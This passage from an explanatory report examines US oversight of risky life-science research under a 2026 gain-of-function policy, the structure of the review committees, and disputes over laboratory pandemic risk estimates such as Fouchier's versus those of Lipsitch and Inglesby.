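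There are sensible reasons to wait until that point. A computer design cannot infect anyone, and many designs would fail in the laboratory. Much of modern biology also uses computer models, so reviewing all of it would overwhelm the committees. But another laboratory could build the virus from the posted sequence, with private money or in another country. The policy exempts the design stage, when information is the only hazard, although its test of societal consequences covers information hazards.

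Officials have known about this gap for years. OSTP asked about computer-based experiments before finishing the 2014 policy, and two commenters wanted the policy to include them. Government advisers discussed the risk from software again in 2022. For now, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

One proposal would apply the check when someone turns a design into physical DNA. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders of synthetic DNA. Such a law could also cover private buyers, whom the federal funding rules mostly don't cover.

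### Who pays, and where

Most American rules on dual-use research are conditions on federal money, so they give the government much power over universities, which depend on its grants, but little over anyone who doesn't need them. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

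In 2022, a case at Boston University showed that the gap could also arise within a university. A team there reported that a hybrid of two strains of the Covid-19 virus had killed 80 per cent of infected mice, while Omicron had killed none and the original strain had killed all of them. Whether the hybrid was more dangerous than its parent therefore depended on which parent it was compared with. The university's biosafety committee had approved the work, but nobody had sent it for federal review under the 2017 framework. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reported the university's position that the rules did not apply because the experiment had no federal funding. Federal grants had helped to pay for some of the tools, however, so the source of the money was also open to argument. The DURC list did not settle the matter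 either, because it contained no coronavirus.

The 2026 policy would close part of this gap. An institution that takes federal life-science money must now check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever funds it, and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF to its main funding agency once a year. Boston University would have had to check the hybrid virus against the definitions and report it if it met either one. But the funding ban would not have stopped an experiment that used no federal money, and an annual report could arrive after the work was finished.

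Institutions that receive no federal life-science funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and are warned that not doing so may affect their chances of getting such funding later. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research in the United States. A company like Tonix could still pay a private laboratory for work like the horsepox synthesis if no other law prevented it.

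Research abroad can come under review because of where it is done. The U.S. government will not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. This includes harmless work, so an American grant could not support a study of rice yields in such a country. The policy requires officials to publish lists of these entities. China is among the countries affected, according to 虎嗅网. In other countries, if oversight is inadequate and the research could reasonably pose a threat, the funding agency must first assess the threat and the institution's ability to manage it.

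### When people are the subjects

The fourth trigger, human participants, covers a great deal of harmless work. A student who interviews 20 nurses about their shifts may need her university's IRB to review the plan, but a dangerous experiment on mice doesn't need IRB approval. Under the Common Rule, the main federal regulations for IRB review, the research risks an IRB considers should not include the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which are much of what makes dual-use research dangerous.

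The trigger can also fail when people clearly are the subjects. For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of happy or sad posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether the users' own posts would change. The posts changed very slightly. The users had accepted the company's general terms of service, but nobody had asked them about the experiment. When the results came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014, many readers were angry that a company had tried to alter people's moods without telling them.

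The Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, and Facebook funded the experiment itself. Two of the paper's three authors had worked on it at Cornell University, but Cornell decided that its IRB did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results. The journal later published an expression of concern, but accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. If a Cornell professor had used a federal grant to run the same experiment, with the same risk to users, an IRB would have had to consider it before it began.

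### Rules in other countries

The World Health Organization's 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* avoids many of these gaps in principle. It deals with accidents, deliberate misuse and dangerous knowledge together, and it addresses companies, funders and publishers as well as governments and scientists. But it is voluntary, and WHO can neither require countries to adopt it nor send inspectors to laboratories.

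Britain relies more on law, at least to prevent accidents. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, both universities and companies must assess the risks of work with modified microbes and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before they first use a site for it. The riskiest classes of work need the regulator's consent. A separate 2001 law requires anyone who holds listed pathogens or toxins to tell the government. Neither law mainly addresses what an attacker could learn from a paper. Scientists usually face that question when they apply for grants, because large funders such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust expect applicants to consider misuse. A British company that pays for its own research may therefore face a strict safety review but no dual-use review.

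The European Union has a similar split. Its directive on genetically modified micro-organisms applies regardless of who funds the work, while applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research fund, must say whether others could misuse their results.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval for it or register it with the authorities. On paper, a private company cannot avoid review by funding the work itself, as it often can in the United States. But officials must still decide which projects are high-risk, and a three-level scale can be as vague as the American test of "significant" consequences.

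## How review bodies work

A project that meets one of these triggers usually goes first to a committee at the researcher's institution. In the United States, that may be an IRB, an IBC or, under the 2026 policy, an institutional review entity (IRE), and a few projects will need all three. Each has at least five members, but they differ in who must sit on them, whether they can stop a project by themselves, and who would notice if they reviewed projects badly.

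### The local committees

Under the Common Rule, an IRB must include at least one scientist, one person whose main concerns are not scientific, and one person with no other tie to the institution. One person, such as a retired local teacher, could fill the last two places. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but can't take part in the decision.

An IRB has the clearest power to refuse. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It can also suspend a study that is under way if the researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The university's leaders may block a study that the IRB approved, but they can't approve one that it rejected.

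Two federal bodies check IRBs: the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, and the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees trials of drugs and medical devices. In 2001, OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for a few days after a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study that an IRB had reviewed poorly and approved.

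An IBC's members must together know enough about recombinant-DNA work to judge its safety. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community, which would be exposed if something escaped. The committee mainly decides how much containment an experiment needs, on a scale from biosafety level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to level 4, for the deadliest. It can require a more secure laboratory or more training, and riskier experiments can't begin until it approves them. Some lower-risk experiments may start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee.

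NIH oversees institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). According to NIH, institutions must register their committees, update the membership every year and report serious problems within 30 days. They must report some accidents immediately, including possible exposures at biosafety levels 3 and 4.

The IRE must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review potential DGOF research, and none may have a conflict of interest with the work under review. The U.S. Government encourages institutions to include local residents and IBC members but doesn't require either. It also doesn't define a conflict of interest, so a university could probably fill all five places with its own biologists. They would know the microbes well, but they must also judge whether the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences", and an economist or a hospital manager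 might be better at that.

The IRE also writes the risk-benefit analysis "in conjunction with" the principal investigator, who leads the project and stands to gain from it. An IRB relies on the investigator's account too, but its members decide without her.

| Body | Members | Outsiders | Main powers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | At least five, including a scientist and a non-scientist | At least one | Approve, change, reject or suspend a study | HHS; Food and Drug Administration |
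| IBC | At least five, with expertise in recombinant DNA | At least two, for the community | Set containment; approve or refuse riskier experiments | NIH |
| IRE | At least five, with expertise in the life sciences | Encouraged | Assess risk; help write the safety plan and oversee it | The funding agency |
| ITPRB | Federal officials and experts in many fields; no set number | Not specified | Recommend whether an agency should fund a project | White House offices receive annual reports on the projects it reviews |

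### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a plant pathologist wants a federal grant to study how a wheat fungus might become resistant to a new fungicide. Farmers would like to know this before they depend on the product. Her study involves no human participants, so it doesn't need IRB review. If she doesn't genetically modify the fungus, the current NIH guidelines don't require IBC approval either. But resistance to an agriculturally useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, and the loss of a wheat crop could do serious economic damage.

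Before applying, an investigator must decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), potential DGOF or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. The U.S. Government tells investigators to consider several kinds of risk, including "informational" and "epistemic" risks, but does not explain how these two differ. The university must then attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that her answer is correct. Its designated contact for DGOF certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

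She concludes that a resistant fungus is a real possibility and declares the project potential DGOF. She and the IRE must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before she submits the proposal. They might write that spores of a resistant strain could blow onto nearby farms, but that early warning could save much larger harvests.

If the agency is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan may cover locks, cybersecurity and advance notice to journals. The requirement to remove any DGOF research from the project's design is harder for her to meet, because she wants to learn how resistance develops. She might study resistant samples that already grow in fields, or work only with the isolated protein that the fungicide targets. Either option would be safer but wouldn't fully answer her original question.

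The policy's definition of a mitigation plan is confusing. Under the policy, a mitigation plan is one that does not allow for "the performance of DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this rules out the category of research that the national board is supposed to review. The drafters probably meant that the changes should make the project safe enough to leave that category, but then it is odd that they also wrote rules for potential DGOF research that has already won funding.

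The plan next goes to the ITPRB. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity, law enforcement and several other fields, and police, intelligence and defence agencies will be able to share what they know. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable". Those 90 days don't include the time she and the IRE spent writing the plan.

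The board is less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and federal officials can sit on it, although no member may have a conflict of interest. The board makes recommendations to the funding agency, which makes the decision. The policy doesn't make clear whether an agency could fund a project the board advised against, and it gives the investigator no right of appeal.

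An urgent project can get a review within 30 days. The head of a research agency may request one, after consulting the president's science and national security advisers, if the work is critical to national security or is needed to respond to a declared health or farming emergency. A sudden epidemic of wheat disease might qualify. The potential benefits must also exceed the potential risks, so the agency head has to make an initial judgment about them before the review, even though assessing them is largely the review's purpose.

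If the board supports the revised project and the agency funds it, the IRE must check at least once a year that the pathologist is following her plan and that the safeguards still suit the work. If the IRE changes the plan, it must send the changes to the agency for approval.

In the second year, she finds that one sample survives the fungicide much better than expected. If this only raises the risk somewhat, she should halt the work and tell the IRE, the university's DGOF contact and the agency, which will consider whether the plan needs to change. If the work may now be DGOF, she must stop at once and notify all three within 24 hours. The policy has no instructions on whether she should then destroy the fungus, store it or send it to a more secure laboratory.

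### If the first answer is wrong

If the pathologist had declared at the start that her project was neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, the IRE and the national board might never have looked at it. Most investigators will give this answer, and usually they will be right, so the system depends on catching the few who are wrong.

The funding agency makes the first outside check. It must review the attestation for every proposal it is considering and identify any dangerous work that the applicant missed. The ITPRB may then randomly audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, but it is not required to audit any.

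If investigators filed 10,000 negative attestations in a year and 20 were wrong, a random audit of a quarter of the files would include five of the wrong ones on average. If the board could check only 1 per cent, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that it included none of them. Even when an audit includes a wrong attestation, the auditor still has to recognise the problem from what the applicant wrote. The board would probably catch more errors if it concentrated on work with dangerous microbes, but the policy provides only for random audits.

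The penalties may make up for some of this. An investigator who deliberately files a false attestation can lose federal funding for up to five years. Her university can too, because an agency may treat her violation as the institution's own. The same penalties can apply to a failure to "recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research", which could include an honest mistake.

Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that universities could also be liable under the False Claims Act. The law lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. A case succeeds only if the falsehood was material, meaning it mattered to the government's decision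 to pay. The 2026 policy requires grant recipients to confirm in advance that compliance is material, which would make a later lawsuit easier. A laboratory technician who knew that an attestation was false would have a financial reason to report it, which could be a more serious threat to a dishonest applicant than a random audit.

### Waiting for the national board

As of 7 October 2026, the new system was not yet fully running. Agencies have until 18 October to establish the ITPRB. Their guidance to institutions is due by 17 November, as is the list of countries, institutions and people of concern. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for implementation guidance, until 16 January 2027, but NIH is working to the 120-day deadline of 17 November. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, also gives the November date in its *Washington Update*.

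Universities have until 16 January to set up their IREs, but the policy is unclear about which universities must do so. One part requires an IRE only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential. Another requires one at every institution with any federal life-science funding, which could include a small college whose only grant pays for a study of frogs.

The suspensions that followed NIH's June 2025 notice, *Implementation Update*, end only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place. In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the affected projects as paused.

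If NIH publishes its guidance on 17 November, and the ITPRB receives a paused project that day and takes the full 90 days, the recommendation will arrive in mid-February 2027. By then, the project could have been on hold for 20 months. This estimate is optimistic, because a university must have its own procedures in place before it can send the agency a potential DGOF proposal. A delay this long may be reasonable for an experiment that could start an epidemic, but it is much harder to defend for the paused antibody studies that involved no work with a pathogen.

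### The panel that reviewed three projects

The ITPRB will not be the first national body to review such work. Under the 2017 framework, the funding agency, usually NIH, was supposed to identify proposals that might enhance a potential pandemic pathogen and refer them to a panel of HHS officials. By early 2023, after about five years, the panel had reviewed only three projects. Two, on bird flu, went ahead, and NIH funded alternative experiments in place of the third. The panel is not known to have rejected any project outright.

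Critics thought that NIH had referred too few projects to the panel. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, accused its officials of failing to send projects that met the definition. NIH also decided whether anyone else would review the projects it wanted to fund. Inglesby and Lipsitch complained in 2019 that the panel worked in secret, so outsiders couldn't tell why it had allowed the bird flu experiments.

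Defenders' simpler explanation was that the framework covered a narrow class of experiments, which few scientists wanted to do. Some may also have changed their plans during the funding pause of 2014 to 2017. In *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum et al., 2023), more than 150 virologists argued that research on dangerous pathogens in the United States was already strictly overseen.

The number three fits both accounts. Choosing between them would require knowing how many borderline proposals NIH considered and why it didn't refer them. The framework applied to research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that HHS had set no standard for what this phrase meant. Two officials could therefore have read the same proposal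 and disagreed about whether to refer it. This supports the critics' view that the referral process was unreliable, but it doesn't show that NIH held back any particular project.

The 2026 policy partly addresses both complaints. The ITPRB must disclose its members' names and publish an annual report on its recommendations. Funding agencies must give the board negative attestations as well as positive ones, so it could find out what the earlier panel never saw. But the annual report has to cover only the projects on which the board made a recommendation. If it covers three projects, the public will not be able to tell whether dangerous proposals are rare or whether applicants and agencies are missing them. Publishing the number of audits and the errors they found would help answer this.

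### The same proposal, different answers

A national board can make its own decisions consistent, but hundreds of institutions will first decide which projects to call potential DGOF. The best evidence on how much local committees disagree comes from IRBs.

Green and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, described seeking approval for one study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review, in which one or a few experienced board members read a low-risk proposal without a full meeting. Ten sites gave it expedited review and 31 required full review. One exempted the study, though it didn't qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky.

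Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, more than two years' work for one person. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12 per cent of sites required any change to the procedures or substance of the study. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted on them.

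McWilliams and colleagues (2003) found similar differences in *Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study*, which followed a cystic fibrosis study through 31 IRBs. Seven used expedited review and 24 used full review. Each board required between one and four consent forms.

In both cases, the applicants measured the disagreement themselves, and they had reason to be annoyed. Both studies were also fairly low-risk, and much of the disagreement was about procedure. Committees might agree more often on a proposal that was obviously dangerous. But decisions on the first study ranged from exemption from review to rejection, depending on the institution, and that range is too wide for differences in paperwork to explain.

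Since January 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies of people at several American sites to use a single IRB. This saves time and prevents contradictory decisions, but a mistake by that board now affects every site. The change makes most sense if the extra boards were mainly correcting consent forms, but participants have lost some protection if those boards were catching real dangers that the others had missed.

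No comparable test of IBCs or IREs seems to exist. The closest evidence is a two-day workshop that Gillum and colleagues held in October 2024 for 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants discussed the 2024 policy in two large sessions and 16 small ones. They worried that institutions would apply the same rules differently, and some said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". They also complained of extra administrative work without extra money.

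The workshop shows what practitioners expected, not how often their committees would have disagreed, because the organisers had invited the participants and the policy never took effect. Still, the participants would have had to make the decisions. They have at least as much to interpret under the 2026 policy, because it has no list of agents to consult.

RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for DGOF that both human experts and AI systems could use in reviews. RAND released the working paper in September, when the agencies could still use it in their guidance, partly to get comments from other researchers.

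Clear criteria should make committees more consistent, but if the criteria omit a dangerous kind of experiment, every committee that follows them will miss it. An agency could test the criteria fairly cheaply before the system is in full use. It could send the same 20 invented proposals to 50 IREs, give RAND's criteria to only some of the IREs, and compare all their answers with those of a panel of specialists. The wheat study could be one of the 20.

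### Public minutes and NIH's draft policy

Outsiders can judge a committee only if they can see some of its work. For years, people who wanted an IBC's minutes had to ask for them, which could go badly, as Edward Hammond's experience shows. NIH now requires institutions to post on a public website the minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after 1 June 2025.

Requiring universities to post minutes makes the most basic failure, a committee that never meets, much easier to detect. NIH's page doesn't report how many institutions have complied, so it is too early to call the rule a success. A student with a list of registered committees could make a first estimate of compliance in a few weeks by checking the institutions' websites. The quality of the reviews would be harder to assess, since minutes may record that a committee approved six projects but omit difficult questions that members raised.

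NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would go further. It would require committees to use a standard template for their minutes and to keep a current member list on the institution's website. Institutions would no longer send NIH that list every year. Instead, a senior official would give a written assurance that the institution will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. NIH wants IBCs to work more like IRBs and the committees that review animal experiments, which it collectively calls the "foundational pillars" of local oversight.

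The draft would also extend the committees' work to unmodified microbes, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause fatal brain disease). If an institution received any NIH money, the policy would apply to all such research there, whoever paid for it. However, it would cover only work with a known or potential risk to human health. It would probably still not cover the wheat fungus project, and the IRE might be the only committee to review it.

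Oversight would have three tiers: federal, institutional and investigator. Riskier work would get closer oversight, and NIH says it wants to remove "red tape" for low-risk research. This could give committees more time for the projects that need it. But someone must first put each project in the right tier, and if the investigator does this, the arrangement will have the same weakness as a negative attestation. NIH has asked the public whether the tiers match the risks.

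Institutions would have to report confirmed or possible laboratory infections, any release that could put the community at risk, and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by a company that trains researchers, adds that a proposed centre would analyse the incident data. At present, an IBC may never hear that the kind of work it approves caused an infection at another university. Committees could learn from national incident data which precautions fail, as long as laboratories report honestly even when an incident might embarrass them.

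Before writing the draft, NIH held six regional listening sessions and considered more than 200 comments. Another round of public comment is still open, and NIH may change any part of the draft afterwards. The final policy would take effect six months after publication. Until then, the existing NIH guidelines remain in force.

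## How reviewers weigh risk against benefit

A review committee has to decide whether an experiment is worth the danger. Risk analysts usually measure the danger as expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic that would kill ten million people has an expected harm of ten deaths, even though it will almost certainly kill nobody. Reviewers can compare this figure with the expected harm of other experiments and with the number of lives the research might save.

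Insurers can use this method for car crashes because they have records of millions of them, but it is much harder to use for a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. People still dispute whether that has ever happened, so reviewers must estimate the probability from smaller accidents. The benefits are uncertain too, since an experiment might lead to a vaccine in twenty years or to nothing. Even a committee that knew both figures would have no agreed limit on how much risk to accept. American applicants will face all these problems when they write the risk-benefit analyses that the 2026 policy requires.

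### Two estimates of the same danger

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam announced that it had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Fouchier hoped such research would help to predict and prevent pandemics, while critics feared that a laboratory accident would cause one.

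Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that creating such pathogens would cause a pandemic. American records for 2004 to 2010 showed four infections at biosafety level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years in laboratories registered to hold select agents, a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by estimates of the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak, which ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. The result was a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did this work.

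They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's seven billion people and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The expected toll came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The article puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which seems to be a slip. Its own assumptions give about 17 million, and only that number fits the expected toll of 2,000.)

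The top of this range is 700 times the bottom, and Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge the numbers. They noted, for example, that many flu laboratories take more precautions than level 3 requires, which would lower the risk. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at levels 2 and 4, so the true infection rate at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2 per cent.

In January 2015, Fouchier calculated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection at his own facility, which ten people could enter, would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

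Fouchier's estimate of the annual probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. He reached it by multiplying seven adjustments together. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed most of these adjustments in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk divided by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The records show no infections with viruses, and he counts per worker | 14 | The records include many laboratory-years of work on bacteria |
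| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Some strains have no vaccine, and the accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | The true figure is probably 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | No data support the number |
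| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | If so, the research is also less useful for predicting pandemics |

The first adjustment corrects the common statistical mistake of assuming that an event nobody has seen in 2,044 laboratory-years must happen less than once in 2,044 years. By a standard rule, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is not far below the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier was trying to improve on.

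Most of the disagreement, though, comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s. Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier had reasons for them. A quarantined worker, for instance, would meet at most one other person, instead of the hundred or so whom an adult normally meets in five days. But quarantine and antiviral drugs help only if someone knows that the worker has been exposed. Together they reduce Fouchier's estimate 500-fold. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they could reduce the risk only about tenfold, however well they worked the other nine times.

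Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed to three accidents at the CDC in 2014. In each one, staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The secure laboratory's airtight cabinets could not protect people in the laboratory that received the material.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) answered that the CDC accidents had infected nobody and that he couldn't see how they changed his calculation. But he acknowledged that his factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from stealing a virus.

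The dispute over ferrets affects the benefits as well as the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets would be dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, and they still considered that exceptionally high. But health officials who used the ferret results to identify threatening strains in the wild would be wrong three times out of four. Fouchier maintained that ferrets remain useful for basic research on how viruses spread, just as mice are useful in immunology. That is reasonable, but such research is a more modest benefit than advance warning of a pandemic.

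Neither side was neutral, since Fouchier was defending his own research and Lipsitch and Inglesby had already concluded that these experiments weren't worth the risk. But their criticisms of his estimate are convincing. His laboratory may well have been much safer than the average one in the American records, but nobody had evidence that it was millions of times safer.

### What Gryphon could and couldn't measure

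By then the US government had stopped new funding for such experiments, and NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of altering flu viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised on the design, called the assessment independent (NSABB, 2016). Gryphon spent eight months on it and produced about a thousand pages. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained that he had less than a month to respond before the board met, so he commented on only one chapter.

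In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) presented an analysis in which his team divided the risk of an accident into three parts: the chance that someone outside containment becomes infected, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm done by a global outbreak. For the first part, they mapped the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could release a virus. For the other two, they used computer simulations of epidemics. Where published data were lacking, they interviewed laboratory workers and safety staff.

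Gryphon found that most accidents would come to nothing. Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of laboratory accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those would become a pandemic. Making a virus more transmissible mattered most for bird flu and for the SARS and MERS viruses, because the natural versions did not spread well enough among people to cause a pandemic. (This was before Covid-19, when a different coronavirus did.)

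Gryphon found theft to be as serious a concern as accidents. A thief might secretly infect members of the public, whereas laboratory workers have health checks and isolation plans. Gryphon calculated that one theft leading to such an infection every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all the accidents. It was less worried about published information on flu, because the methods were already in print. That conclusion leaves out Bostrom's attention hazard, the risk that a new paper could direct an attacker to an old one.

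The experiments also had benefits. Gryphon judged some of the experiments critical, including work that gives laboratory animals a coronavirus disease resembling the human one so that researchers can test treatments. For other purposes, such as finding ideas for new coronavirus vaccines, it thought safer methods could also work.

However, Gryphon did not produce a reliable figure for the absolute risk, which Lipsitch and Inglesby had hoped an assessment would provide. Most laboratory accidents begin with human error. Apart from some data on animal bites, Gryphon found very little on how often people in life-science laboratories make mistakes, so it had to use error rates from other industries. Casagrande said this ruled out a rigorous estimate of absolute risk.

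Gryphon therefore focused on how much riskier an altered virus was than the natural one, since errors in the borrowed rates would affect both and largely cancel out. One example was a recently circulating seasonal flu strain altered so that people's existing immunity no longer recognised it. The altered strain was two to three times as likely as the original to escape local control and might cause ten times as many deaths, so the alteration multiplied the risk by 20 to 30.

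A reviewer still can't tell from the relative increase in risk whether to allow the experiment, because thirty times a negligible risk may also be negligible. Casagrande pointed out that researchers down the hall may be working on a natural virus that is more dangerous than the altered one. He thought much of the public argument came from unstated disagreement about how much risk was acceptable.

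The choice of comparison can also change the answer. In January 2016, Gryphon treated the 1918 flu virus as the most dangerous natural strain. By February, it had accounted for the partial immunity to that virus that many people had gained from the 2009 pandemic, and it ranked the 1957 pandemic strain as the most dangerous instead. The 1957 strain was about a tenth as deadly to those it infected, but Gryphon expected it to infect more than a hundred times as many people.

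### When the safety argument might be wrong

Better data would not remove every source of error, because the reasoning that turns data into a risk estimate can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

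P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The overall risk is the average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance of each.

Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

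A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. A paper can also have a serious flaw that nobody notices. People get even simple sums wrong, including when lives depend on them, and hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

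The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In the example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total risk to about two in a billion. Someone could therefore choose a high number to stop an experiment or a low one to let it go ahead. The formula can't be used to decide which number is right, but it shows that a reviewer should spend more time on what happens if the argument fails than on whether the report's figure should be one in a billion or one in ten billion.

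Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate already close to zero can be far too low but only slightly too high. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. They also suggest looking for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, in reply to the objection that no experiment could ever pass because any argument might be wrong. If each of two independent arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. In the example above, that would bring the total risk back down to about two in a billion. Two safety studies that use the same accident records are not independent, so this calculation would not apply to them.

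Lipsitch and Inglesby thought Fouchier's estimate particularly needed this correction. Suppose a reviewer is 99 per cent sure that Fouchier is right, and thinks that if he is wrong, the risk is 0.01 per cent a year, the lowest figure in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The reviewer should then put the risk at about one in a million a year, some 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Correcting a risk estimate for the chance that it is wrong matters only when the estimated risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth a committee's time, but the same chance of a billion deaths has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about lawsuits over scientific experiments, where an estimate of a very low probability is not robust if the chance that the estimate is wrong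 is much larger.

### Rules for deciding

Reviewers who agree on every estimate of risk and benefit may still disagree about how to weigh them. NIH commissioned a separate ethics paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*, partly to examine frameworks for making such decisions.

The simplest rule is to maximise expected value, which means approving an experiment if its expected benefit minus its expected harm is greater than that of any other use of the money. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that scientists and funders already choose between projects in this way. Safer research that the same money could pay for might also lead to discoveries nobody can foresee. The possibility of such discoveries is therefore not in itself a reason to choose a risky experiment, although people who defend one sometimes cite it.

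Under this rule, anyone could block almost any project by imagining a big enough disaster, because a high enough death toll outweighs even a minuscule probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses it as an objection to taking small risks of AI disaster seriously, and replies that the probabilities people actually claim for AI are far from tiny. The same reply works for enhanced flu, since Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of up to one in a thousand per laboratory-year may be wrong but is not minuscule. The paper also argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice.

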